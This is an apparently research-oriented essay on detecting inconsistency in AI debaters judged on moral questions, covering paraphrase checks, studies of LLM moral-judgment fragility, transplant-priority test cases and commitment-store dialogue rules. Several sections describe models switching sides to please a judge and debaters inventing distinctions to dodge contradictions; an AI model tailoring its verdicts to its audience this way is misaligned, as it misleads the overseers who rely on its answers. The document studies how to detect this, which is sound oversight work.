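The last step is to count only the conflict that this random variation doesn't explain. Suppose a debater favors the younger patient in a share $p$ of sessions with the first wording and $q$ with the second. One answer from each wording will disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two answers to the same wording will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ for the first and $2q(1-q)$ for the second. Subtracting the average of those two leaves a simple expression for the excess:

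$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

A debater that favors the younger patient 90% of the time under both wordings will contradict itself across wordings 18% of the time by chance. The excess over chance is zero, so penalizing the debater for that 18% would be a false alarm. If the second wording lowers its support for the younger patient to 50%, its answers will disagree half the time. Chance accounts for 34 percentage points of that disagreement, and the change in wording accounts for the other 16.

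Finding an excess takes more sessions than one might expect. With ten sessions per wording, a gap as large as nine against five would occur by chance about one time in seven. With twenty, a gap as large as eighteen against ten would occur by chance about one time in seventy.

### Measurements on moral dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) applied such a check to everyday quarrels. The study used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts, and four other models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is at fault, both are, neither is, or fault can't be determined from the post.

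Some rewrites made surface changes, by deleting a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one. Others changed the narrator's voice, either by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's vocabulary or by retelling the story in the third person about "the main person." The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. The first column shows how often a model's verdict varied across three runs of the unaltered post. The last shows how often the verdict changed on 100 unaltered posts when the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict instead of after.

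| Model | Disagreed with itself in three identical runs | Surface change | Change of narrator | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface changes did little more than chance would, since 7.5% is within the models' range of self-disagreement, 4 to 13%. This comparison is a bit generous to the models, because the first column counts a post if any one of three answers differs, while the other columns compare a single new answer with the majority of the three. A comparable figure for chance would be roughly one to two thirds of the first column, or about 3 to 6% on average, so the surface changes probably had a small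 effect of their own. For GPT-4.1, their rate is higher than even the first column's figure. The rate for the change of narrator is higher than that figure for every model, by 16 percentage points on average.

The flips were concentrated in unclear cases. Across all the rewrites, including some that added a persuasive remark, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that the other party was at fault. Of all the flips, 58% reversed whether the narrator deserved blame.

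*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) reported much better results for five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Madur wrote ten scenarios in two wordings each and gave every wording to the models three times, with and without extended reasoning. Each model gave both wordings the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a model that scored nine could still have a flip rate close to those in the March study. A choice between yes and no also leaves less room for flips than a choice among five verdicts.

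The format of the answer matters about as much as the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models 1,200 of their texts in three formats: verdict first, explanation first, and with the instructions moved to the system message, which is a separate place for instructions that apply throughout a conversation. Verdicts from different formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. A judge who changes the format along with the wording can't tell which one changed the verdict, so a paraphrase check has to keep the format fixed.

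A model can give conflicting answers because it favors the word "yes" or "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 20 well-known dilemmas 1.35 million times, each time in a fresh session. Some versions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed the action, so a model with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, tended to say no to both. Its lean toward "no" was 0.91 on a scale where 1 means giving the same word every time. A preference for whichever option came last on the page accounted for 0.21 of this, and a preference for the word itself accounted for the other 0.70. The lean was largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view.

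Huang could tell the two apart because the models had also rated each course of action on numerical scales. Those ratings varied much less between equivalent wordings, even after Huang subtracted the variation expected from random sampling. So a model can have a fairly stable opinion that a yes-or-no question doesn't reveal, and a judge who penalized it for answering no twice would mostly be penalizing a habit of speech.

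Huang's remedy was to let the models state their decision in their own words and have a second model record it. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and they never recorded opposite decisions. This method suits debate because debaters already argue in prose. But the question still has to ask for a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the post with no instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%.

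### Does a new narrator make a new question?

The 24.3% shows a serious inconsistency only if the retold story poses the same question. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, though 6% failed some other test, such as keeping the original tone. That error rate matters because the surface changes flipped only 7.5% of verdicts.

Some of the published examples also seem to change more than the reviewers' finding suggests. One post describes a quarrel about a gaming chair that a man had told the narrator to keep after they broke up, and the third-person version changed "my ex" to "their partner." A surface change to a post about a body-image dispute deleted the narrator's height, age and weight. At least three of the four models changed their verdict in each case, and it is hard to call that a mistake without reading the whole post. Van Nuenen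 and Sachdeva acknowledge that even careful retellings can affect how intentional an act seems or how close the reader feels to the people involved.

Retelling a first-person account in the third person changes the evidence, even if every fact stays the same. A reader of "I did nothing wrong" knows that one party to the quarrel chose the facts, and may suspect that some are missing. In the third person, the same events read like a neutral report. A model that treats the third-person version as more reliable isn't applying inconsistent moral standards.

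Philosophers have argued over the same point by testing one another. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) gave 62 professional philosophers a story in which a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free the rest if a visitor kills one. When the visitor was "you," 36% said the visitor was obliged to shoot, compared with 9% when the visitor was "Jim." In a second experiment, 49 philosophers considered a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless a bystander diverted it toward one. When the bystander was "you," 89% said diverting it was permissible, compared with 64% when the bystander was "John." Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with more of them judging the shooting obligatory and the diversion permissible when the story was about Jim or John than when it was about "you."

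Tobia and colleagues consider this an error, since nobody has offered a good reason why an act should be obligatory for one person and not for another in exactly the same position. A defender could reply that "you" stands in for something that matters, perhaps that philosophers trust their own motives more than Jim's. But the defender would then have to show that philosophers do trust their own motives more, and that they are right to.

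The same burden makes sense for a debater. If it reverses its verdict when the narrator changes, the judge should ask it what the relevant difference is before counting the two verdicts as inconsistent. In a question about who was to blame for a quarrel, the debater could fairly reply that the first account came from an interested party. That reply would not justify a reversal on the transplant list, because the patients' ages and medical needs are the same whether the surgeon or a reporter describes them.

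Changing a person's gender should not change a moral judgment. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), nine models labeled 27 linguistic variants of each sentence "fair" or "unfair." Most models rarely changed a "fair" label but often changed "unfair" to "fair." A judge who used only the fair cases to estimate how often a debater normally changes its answer would underestimate the rate for unfair cases.

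### Changing the judge

A debater can pass every paraphrase check and still tell each judge what they want to hear. In a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models switched sides to suit a judge's described personality. The study is good evidence of this problem because of how the researchers chose their questions.

They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer to a question as its prior view. They then asked a paraphrase of each question and dropped the question if any model departed from its prior view, which left 145. If the models' failures were independent, each model would have to fail only about 17% of the time to eliminate that many questions. The models rarely changed their answers when the wording stayed the same, so most of the failures probably came from the paraphrase rather than chance.

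Every model had therefore held its position under rewording on every question that remained, but many then abandoned it to suit an audience. In one example, a model that put a person's duty above retribution had to choose a side in front of a judge described as vindictive and fond of vigilante justice. Detecting this sort of tailoring requires changing the judge, because checking more wordings in front of the same one wouldn't reveal it.

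All four models won more often when they argued for their prior view than when they argued against it, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the choice of judge could also explain this result. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, never adopted the described personality and had instructions to stay objective, so the debaters were appealing to a personality the judge didn't have. It also chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, so it probably had opinions of its own. If those resembled the debaters' opinions, a model defending its prior view was usually defending the judge's view as well.

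A judge also can't count on insincere arguments to sound worse. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments in which the same model argued for and against its prior view on a question. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which, and it tended to rate the argument against the prior view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing for a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate work, as lying does in people, but they aren't sure the comparison applies to AI.

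A rule that compares answers across judges could work like the paraphrase check. The debater would answer Question 1 in several fresh sessions, some with different descriptions of the judge and some with none. The sessions without a description would show how often the debater switches sides anyway, as the models in the 2025 study occasionally did. The rule should compare only the verdicts, not the speeches. A debater may talk about survival curves to a surgeon and extra birthdays to a patient's family, provided that it ranks the same patient first.

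Comparing a debater's answers across wordings and audiences works only if the debater picks its own side. In many debate experiments the researchers assign the sides, so a debater that defends the younger patient in one debate and the older patient in another is following the rules. When the debater does choose, the comparison removes the benefit of switching, but the debater could still work out which answer most judges like and give that one to everybody.

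### How much conflict to allow

People aren't consistent either, even those trained in philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One question offered a choice between a safe program and a gamble during a disaster. When the options stated how many people would die, 79% of the philosophers preferred the gamble, compared with 32% when equivalent options stated how many would be saved. These figures compare different philosophers, since each answered only one version first, but a gap of 47 points means that the wording would have decided the answer for at least 47% of them. The gap for the other group was 40 points.

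The order of the cases also affected ratings. Respondents rated two trolley cases, one in which a bystander flips a switch and one in which the bystander pushes a man in front of the trolley. Of those who saw the switch case first, 24% rated the two acts the same, compared with 45% of those who saw it second. Specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers. Making respondents pause and asking them to imagine other ways of describing the case didn't help either.

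The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," which would make the safe program more attractive under that wording and could make the philosophers' answers reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second question each person saw, but answers to that question moved toward an even split.

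Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order of cases also changed the principles people endorsed. Their 2015 study found no such effect on philosophers. This effect would be especially awkward for debate, because a judge later holds debaters to the principles they endorse.

These figures show how strong framing effects can be, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much inconsistency to allow a debater, because the check exists to catch errors like a 47-point gap. A better basis is how often people change their answers when nothing about the question has changed, which researchers have measured on questions very similar to the one about the transplant list.

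Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On easy choices, people departed from their usual answer 1% of the time or less. In the second experiment, for example, almost everyone chose a patient who would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents over one who would gain five years and had none. On controversial choices, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6 to 20% among 404 people, again with more changes on harder comparisons. Some of those people seem to have changed how they weighed the patients' circumstances, while others answered less predictably, and counting changed answers isn't enough to tell these groups apart.

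A single limit on how often a debater may reverse itself would therefore be unfair. An honest debater that finds a question close will sometimes favor one side and sometimes the other, and the limit would penalize it for taking on hard questions. Reversing one time in ten is suspicious on the easy kidney case but not on Question 1, where thoughtful people waver at least that often.

The allowance could be set separately for each question by measuring how often the debater reverses its answer. Repeating one wording isn't quite enough, because developers can set a model to give nearly the same output every time. Such a model may still be almost evenly split between two answers, and then any trivial edit can change which one it gives. The measurement should therefore include a few clearly irrelevant edits, such as a change in the weather on the day of the operation. A conflict would count only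 if a real paraphrase, or a new judge, produced more reversals than those edits did.

The debater should also be able to say that a question is close, ideally by giving a probability. Moving from 55% to 45% confidence that the younger patient should come first reverses the verdict, but the change is small, and the betting measure from the forecasting tests would barely penalize it. A debater that called every question close to avoid all penalties would give the judge very little reason to take its side.

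## Comparing verdicts on parallel cases

Verdicts on parallel cases can't contradict each other by themselves, because the cases involve different patients. When a judge only rewords a question, the patients stay the same, so opposite answers do contradict each other. Suppose a debater prioritizes the 30-year-old over the 60-year-old, but refuses to prioritize a patient without a disability over a patient of the same age who has one. Both verdicts could be right, so anyone who accuses the debater of inconsistency has to add a premise that connects the two cases.

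### What turns two verdicts into a conflict

The opponent could set out the accusation like this:

1. In Question 1, the patient who can expect to live longer (the 30-year-old) should come first.
2. In Question 2, the patient who can expect to live longer (the one without the disability) should not come first.
3. No morally relevant difference separates the two cases.
4. If no morally relevant difference separates two cases, they should get the same verdict.

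At least one of these premises must be false. The debater can deny premise 1 by withdrawing what it said about age, premise 2 by accepting that the disabled patient ranks lower, or premise 3 by naming a relevant difference between the cases. Premise 4 is much harder to deny. The opponent's weak point is usually premise 3, because nobody can prove that two cases have no relevant difference. The opponent can only challenge the debater to name one and then examine the answer.

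The opponent's job is easier if the debater has already accepted a principle that covers both cases, as it did in Question 1 by giving priority to patients with more expected years. Together with the facts of Question 2, that principle implies that premise 2 is false, so the opponent doesn't need premises 3 and 4. The debater must give up either the principle or its answer to Question 2.

In 2012, the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar gave an account of moral consistency reasoning, their name for how people deal with such conflicts. Paulo (2019) explains in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* that Campbell and Kumar call two responses to similar cases practically inconsistent if the responses would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case.

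Their main example is the true story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother reluctantly decided to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the whole family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what a family in Oslo should do if he were the one at their door. She found surrendering Marius repugnant, could see no relevant difference between him and Jan, and changed her mind about Jan. She couldn't point to kinship as the difference, because Marius would be as much a stranger to the Oslo family as Jan was to hers. She could also have been consistent by concluding that the Oslo family should surrender Marius, but she gave up the verdict she was less sure of.

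Paulo points out that a hard choice need not involve inconsistency. Jean-Paul Sartre had a student who had good reasons both to care for his mother and to join the Free French, and couldn't decide between them. A debater that says both patients have a strong claim to the organ is likewise describing a dilemma, and penalizing it for that would be a false alarm.

### What universalizability rules out

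The best-known defense of premise 4 comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgments are universalizable: someone who judges that a person ought to do something must make the same judgment about anyone else in the same kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his example of three people, A, B and C. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. B can say "I will put A into prison" without committing to anything about anyone else, but in saying "I ought to put A into prison," B accepts a principle by which C ought to imprison B. Most people in B's position would rather withdraw the judgment than accept that.

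A debater that denied premise 4 would have to say that one patient should come first and that another patient, alike in every way that matters, should not. It could not justify the difference, since any reason would apply to both patients.

Still, universalizability allows very specific rules. Hare distinguished universal rules, which mention no particular individual, from general ones, which cover a wide range of situations. "Always give true evidence on oath" is much less general than "Always tell the truth," but it is just as universal. The rule that patients with more expected years come first except when a disability causes the gap is also universal, and it would still be universal with forty exceptions. Universalizability therefore stops a debater from favoring a patient simply for being that patient, but not from using a distinction it has just made up.

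Hare relied on people's concern for themselves to deal with invented distinctions. B might construct a rule that lets B imprison A but protects B from C, but B would also have to accept being imprisoned under that rule if B were in A's place. In 1963, Hare conceded that this argument wouldn't move a "fanatic" who was so convinced that debtors deserve harsh treatment that he would accept prison himself. An AI debater is even harder to move because it will never need an organ, so in a debate the safeguards against invented distinctions have to come from the rules.

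### Three replies on the transplant list

Suppose both patients in Question 2 are 40 years old. With a transplant, the patient without the disability would live to 80 and the disabled patient to 60. Under the expected-years principle, the patient without the disability has priority because they would live another 40 years, compared with 20 for the disabled patient.

The debater can accept this result and argue that the organ does twice as much good there. That answer is consistent, but the judge may find it unacceptable, and it comes close to what some laws forbid. According to the US Administration for Community Living, a federal rule bars health care providers from limiting treatment by any measure that discounts the value of extra life because of a disability. The debater could reply that it values every year equally and is only counting fewer of them, but the disabled patient would still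 lose the place because of the disability.

If the debater drops the principle instead, it needs a new reason for its verdict on Question 1. In *Intergenerational Equity*, the economist Alan Williams (1997) examined one possible reason, the "fair innings" idea that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, perhaps seventy years, but to nothing beyond that. On this view, the 30-year-old comes first because they have lived only 30 years, regardless of how many lie ahead. In Question 2, both patients have lived 40 years, so neither comes first on that ground. In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, Williams (2001) also wanted to count the quality of past years, which would give extra weight to someone with a long-term disability. A debater that adopted his whole view might therefore rank the disabled patient first, the reverse of what its original principle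 implied.

The debater's remaining option is to restrict the principle to gaps that come from age, as the honest debater might, because everyone passes through every age. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed this idea in *Justice between Age Groups* (1983), which imagines a person who must budget a fixed allowance of health care over a lifetime. That person might sensibly reserve expensive life-extending treatment for their younger years, which improves the chance of reaching a normal age, and spend the savings on better support in old age. If everyone lives under the same scheme all their lives, giving the young priority moves resources from one part of each life to another. As Daniels puts it, an age criterion "operates within a life and not between lives." Ranking people by race or sex, however, takes from some people and gives to others, and the debater can say the same of a lasting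 disability.

Critics have found gaps in this argument. Gosseries (2014), in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, accepts that aging matters here but argues that the fact that people's ages change doesn't by itself explain why. He also notes that not everyone lives to belong to every age group. Following the philosopher Hugh Lazenby, Davies makes a related objection in *Ageing and terminal illness*, that Daniels has to assume everyone will live to the same age.

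The debater can answer part of this criticism by saying more carefully that every 60-year-old has already been 30, even though not every 30-year-old will reach 60. The opponent could then object that a 60-year-old who joins the list on the day the hospital adopts the rule never had priority at 30. This objection casts doubt on whether the distinction is fair, at least until the rule has been in force for a lifetime, but it doesn't show that the debater is inconsistent.

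### How a third case tests a distinction

A tailoring debater could offer the same distinction just to escape the contradiction. To find out whether the debater will stand by it, the opponent needs another case to which it applies. Campbell and Kumar's account includes such a test, which Paulo illustrates with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people believe they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even at the cost of a new suit, but needn't give up luxuries to feed a starving child abroad. The reasoning then has five steps:

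1. People react to both cases intuitively, and feel a duty only to the drowning child.
2. They notice that the cases are alike and look for a difference, such as distance.
3. They consider whether distance matters in itself. If it doesn't seem to, they feel the conflict and want to resolve it.
4. They either revise the verdict they find less convincing or propose another difference, for example that nobody else can save the drowning child.
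5. If they propose another difference, someone describes a new case without it, and the process starts again. Singer imagined other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. He argued that their inaction doesn't release anyone from the duty to save the child, so the existence of other possible donors is no excuse either.

In a debate, the opponent would supply the new case and the judge would decide whether the proposed difference matters.

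Williams has a case that suits the transplant list. He describes two groups with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years, and suggests telling people first that the groups are children of professionals and children of unskilled manual workers, then that they are females and males. Question 3 could be whether a professional's child should rank above a manual worker's child of the same age because of those five extra years. A debater that restricted its principle to age must say no, since people don't all pass through every social class as they age, while one that only made an exception for disability must say yes.

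Judges in common-law courts face a similar problem when they depart from a precedent. Paulo cites two conditions from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz: the new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the earlier case. The restriction to age and the exception for disability both meet these conditions, since each narrows the expected-years principle and still puts the 30-year-old first in Question 1. So Raz's conditions can't replace the third case.

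Question 4 may also be necessary. In it, a 30-year-old with an unrelated cancer would live only five more years with a transplant, while a 60-year-old would live twenty. The table shows which patient gets priority under each possible reason, or "neither" if neither patient does.

| Reason | Question 1: age | Question 2: disability | Question 3: class | Question 4: cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expected years | 30-year-old | Patient without disability | Professional's child | 60-year-old |
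| More expected years, except when a disability causes the gap | 30-year-old | Neither | Professional's child | 60-year-old, unless cancer is a disability |
| More expected years, but only when age causes the gap | 30-year-old | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Fewer years lived so far | 30-year-old | Neither | Neither | 30-year-old |

The last three reasons lead to the same verdicts on Questions 1 and 2, so the judge can't tell from those verdicts which reason the debater relies on. On Question 3, the exception for disability leads to a different verdict from the other two, and on Question 4, the restriction to age and the fair innings view lead to different verdicts. If a debater claims to rely on the restriction to age but puts the 30-year-old first in Question 4, it needs to give the judge a further reason.

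An unexpected answer may still have a good explanation. Williams notes that the gap in life expectancy is about the same between classes as between the sexes, but the gap in healthy years is not. Manual workers' families have shorter lives and more pain and disability, whereas women live longer than men but in slightly worse health. A debater concerned about healthy years could consistently respond more strongly to the class gap than to the gap between men and women. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has criticized what he calls the additive fallacy, the assumption that a feature which counts in one case must count in the same way in every other. Expected years could matter a great deal in some comparisons and not at all in others, but the debater would have to say which, and the opponent could then test that claim with another case.

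### Discouraging invented distinctions

A debater that sees each case before it states its principle can always make the principle fit. The judge could prevent this by asking for the principle and its exceptions before revealing any cases. The principle must be definite enough for someone else to work out its verdicts, because a vague one can never conflict with any verdict. Williams complains that a mere list of relevant principles "could provide justification for almost any decision."

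The drawback is that an honest debater may not know its principle in advance. Hare observed that accepting "Never tell lies" is harder than deciding about a single lie, because the general command covers countless situations nobody has considered. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whom Paulo quotes, discovers principles by collecting judgments about many cases, and advises others to be ready for a surprise. The debater should therefore be free to revise its principle, as long as it announces the change and accepts what the new version implies for earlier cases.

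Another safeguard is to let the opponent choose the next case. A debater that knew which cases were coming could prepare a distinction that fit them all, but an opponent will look for the case where the distinction works worst, much as the genetic algorithm searched for chess positions. The opponent may also slant its description of the case. Paulo shows that Baalsrud's story can be described as helping someone in danger or as protecting one's family, and the two descriptions favor different verdicts. So the debater should be able to dispute the description before it answers. The judge could also put the same case to the opponent, which would discourage it from choosing cases in which every answer looks bad.

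The judge could also deduct points for each exception. Suppose a debater loses three points for an unexplained conflict and one point for an exception it adds after seeing a case. The opponent asks about gaps in life expectancy caused by disability, class and sex. A debater that leaves all three conflicts unexplained loses nine points, and one that adds a separate exception each time loses three. A debater that restricts its principle to age loses only one, because the same restriction covers all three cases. If there were no penalty for exceptions, a debater could add one for every case that conflicts with its principle and never lose a point.

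However, the number of exceptions depends on how the debater words them. "Except when the gap has an unfair cause" looks like one exception but could cover any case the debater wants. The judge would have to ask what makes a cause unfair, and count another exception if the answer changed from case to case.

### Views that really have many parts

Some moral views need exceptions. Kamm warns against dismissing judgments about cases just because they conflict with a simple principle, and Williams says that moral problems usually involve several principles, none of which always overrides the others. An honest debater might believe that expected years, years already lived, urgency and past suffering all matter, and learn how they combine only as the cases arrive. It would be penalized for each refinement, while a debater that counted only expected years would not be penalized at all, so the penalty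 could favor a simple theory whether or not it was right.

The judge can reduce this unfairness by penalizing only what the debater adds after seeing a case, and by cancelling the penalty if the addition also settles later cases that the opponent chose. A debater with several aims could also state the weight of each in advance. Williams shows how to find such weights. He asks people to choose between two extra years of life for everyone and four extra years for only the worse-off half of the population, then reduces the four to three and to two until they switch.

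Suppose a debater says that a year for the worse-off group is worth 1.5 times a year for the better-off group. Two years for everyone are then worth $2 \times 1.5 + 2 = 5$. Four years for the worse-off group alone are worth $4 \times 1.5 = 6$, so the debater should prefer that option. If the worse-off group would gain only three years, worth 4.5, the debater should prefer two years for everyone. This position has two aims and no exceptions, and the opponent can test it on any other pair of numbers. Williams suggests that a public health agency could publish its weights and use them to check its own consistency. But he says that people's willingness to trade one good for another depends on the starting point, so a single weight may misrepresent an honest view.

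### Models tested within one ethical theory

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (August 2026) tested whether models are consistent within one ethical theory. They covered deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules; utilitarianism, by outcomes; and virtue ethics, by the character the actions express. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a person tells a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. The others concern how to divide a library budget, whether to fund care for ten dying children or screening that would save 50 adults a year, and whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.

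Every prompt gave a scenario, added a sentence that appealed to one theory without naming it, and asked, "Is this morally correct?" There were three such sentences for each scenario and theory, making 36 prompts. Three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each responded to all of them, giving 108 answers. Human annotators and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. The researchers then compared pairs of answers from the same model on the same scenario and theory. Each cell of the table shows how many of the nine pairs, three per model, they judged to conflict.

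| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing a library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing a hospital program | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing an employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total, out of 36 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Across the whole table in Nokhiz and colleagues' paper, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18%. Llama accounted for ten of these conflicts, GPT-OSS for five and Mistral for four. The paper emphasizes contradiction rates of up to 78%, a figure that comes from the seven conflicts in one cell.

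Even 18% may be too high, because the sentences added to the fixed scenario changed more than its tone. One deontological prompt called the lie a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth and asked whether that was correct. Another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person and asked whether that was correct. The prompts appealed to opposing duties and asked about opposite actions, and the models had never ranked the two duties. The researchers also didn't measure how often answers to an identical prompt would conflict by chance.

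Nokhiz and colleagues counted Llama's answers to those two prompts as a conflict. Both answers allowed that the lie might be an act of compassion. One said whether the lie was right depended on motivations and consequences, and the other said it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. These criteria differ, but a person could accept both, so the answers don't contradict each other. The researchers also describe a contradiction between two of Llama's answers about the employee, although their results list no conflicts for Llama on that scenario under virtue ethics.

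The bail experiment, which altered suspects' records, came closer to testing parallel cases. A stricter version of this study would have each model state its principle first and then change the facts of the scenario. It would also let the model correct the logical translation of its answer before anyone counted a contradiction.

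## Keeping a record of what a debater has committed to

A judge can hold a debater to a principle stated three questions ago only if somebody wrote it down and both sides agree that it still stands. Philosophers who study argument have worked on how to keep such records since the early 1970s, when Charles Hamblin published formal models of dialogue. In these models, each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements they currently stand behind. Fixed rules determine how each thing a speaker says changes the list.

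### What adds a statement and what removes one

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the main systems of this kind and sets out the moves and rules they share.

| Move | Example | Effect on the speaker's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The 30-year-old should come first." | Adds the statement |
| Why | "Why should the 30-year-old come first?" | None |
| Since | "Because she has more years to live." | Adds the reasons |
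| Concede | "I accept that she would live longer." | Adds the statement |
| Retract | "I no longer say that she should come first." | Removes the statement |
| Question | "Should a disability lower a patient's rank?" | None |

A debater's list of commitments doesn't have to match what it believes. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. Keeping commitments separate from beliefs makes the list practical for supervising AI, since a judge can read what a debater has said but usually can't tell what it believes.

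The record should include both claims and concessions, but mark which is which, because they create different obligations. Krabbe (1999) explains in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* that speakers must defend their claims and reasons when challenged. A concession only allows the other side to use the statement in its own arguments, so it makes no sense to ask the speaker to prove it.

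In the simplest systems, one speaker defends a thesis and the other doubts it. The defender wins when the opponent concedes the thesis, and the opponent wins when the defender retracts it. The defender can retract any other claim without losing. In AI debate, a judge picks the winner whether or not either debater concedes, so the record of each debater's commitments is evidence for the judge to weigh.

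Systems also differ in how they treat contradictions in a speaker's list. Some forbid any move that would make the list inconsistent. Hamblin instead lets the other side demand a resolution, and the speaker then has to withdraw one of the conflicting statements.

### Six turns on the transplant list

Four statements are enough to show how the list works:

- Verdict 1: the 30-year-old should rank above the 60-year-old.
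- Principle: the patient with more expected years should come first.
- Fact: the 30-year-old has more expected years.
- Verdict 2: the disabled patient in Question 2 should not rank lower.

| Turn | Move | Defender's list | Opponent's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender claims Verdict 1 | Verdict 1 | Empty |
| 2 | Opponent asks why | Verdict 1 | Empty |
| 3 | Defender gives Principle and Fact as reasons | Verdict 1, Principle, Fact | Empty |
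| 4 | Opponent concedes Fact and asks whether the disabled patient should rank lower | Verdict 1, Principle, Fact | Fact |
| 5 | Defender says no | Verdict 1, Principle, Fact, Verdict 2 | Fact |
| 6 | Opponent demands a resolution | Verdict 1, Principle, Fact, Verdict 2 | Fact |

At turn 4, the opponent avoids conceding Principle. Under rules that Krabbe and Douglas Walton developed in 1995, anyone who grants all the premises of an argument must also grant its conclusion or take back a premise. If the opponent had conceded both Principle and Fact, it would have been committed to Verdict 1 and lost the debate.

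After turn 5, Verdict 2 and Principle conflict on the defender's list, because the patient without the disability would live longer and so comes first under Principle. The defender can resolve the conflict by withdrawing either one. Withdrawing Verdict 1 would lose the debate and leave the conflict in place.

If the defender withdraws Principle, Walton and Krabbe's rules also remove Fact from its list, because the two reasons supported Verdict 1 only in combination. Verdict 1 stays on the list, but nothing supports it, so the opponent can ask why again. The defender might answer that expected years count only when age causes the gap, and this new reason goes on the list. If it can't find a new reason, it has to retract Verdict 1 and loses.

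### People and models under formal rules

In a real debate, someone has to decide what kind of move each sentence is and whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform, PERSUASIO, that uses language models for this job and applies rules adapted from Prakken's to ordinary text. The participants were 13 computer science students and nine setups built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model argued on its own, as a team of specialized agents, and as a team that could also look up examples of political argument.

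All 192 debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The researchers assigned one side to the political left and the other to the right. A debate ended when someone conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person took part, the debate was a draw.

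Robinson and colleagues then ranked the 22 participants in two ways. In the first, 3,234 crowdworkers compared four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The models took the top nine places. In the second, based on wins and losses under the formal rules, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. (Robinson and colleagues write six, but their published ranking lists five.) GPT-4o with agents and retrieval, which the crowdworkers ranked first, came 13th under the formal rules. The student who came first under those rules ranked 15th with the crowdworkers.

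This doesn't show that people argue better than models. Students also took the bottom eight places in the formal ranking, and they placed 14th on average, compared with 8th for the models. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests. The crowdworkers also judged only short excerpts, while the formal result depended on the whole debate.

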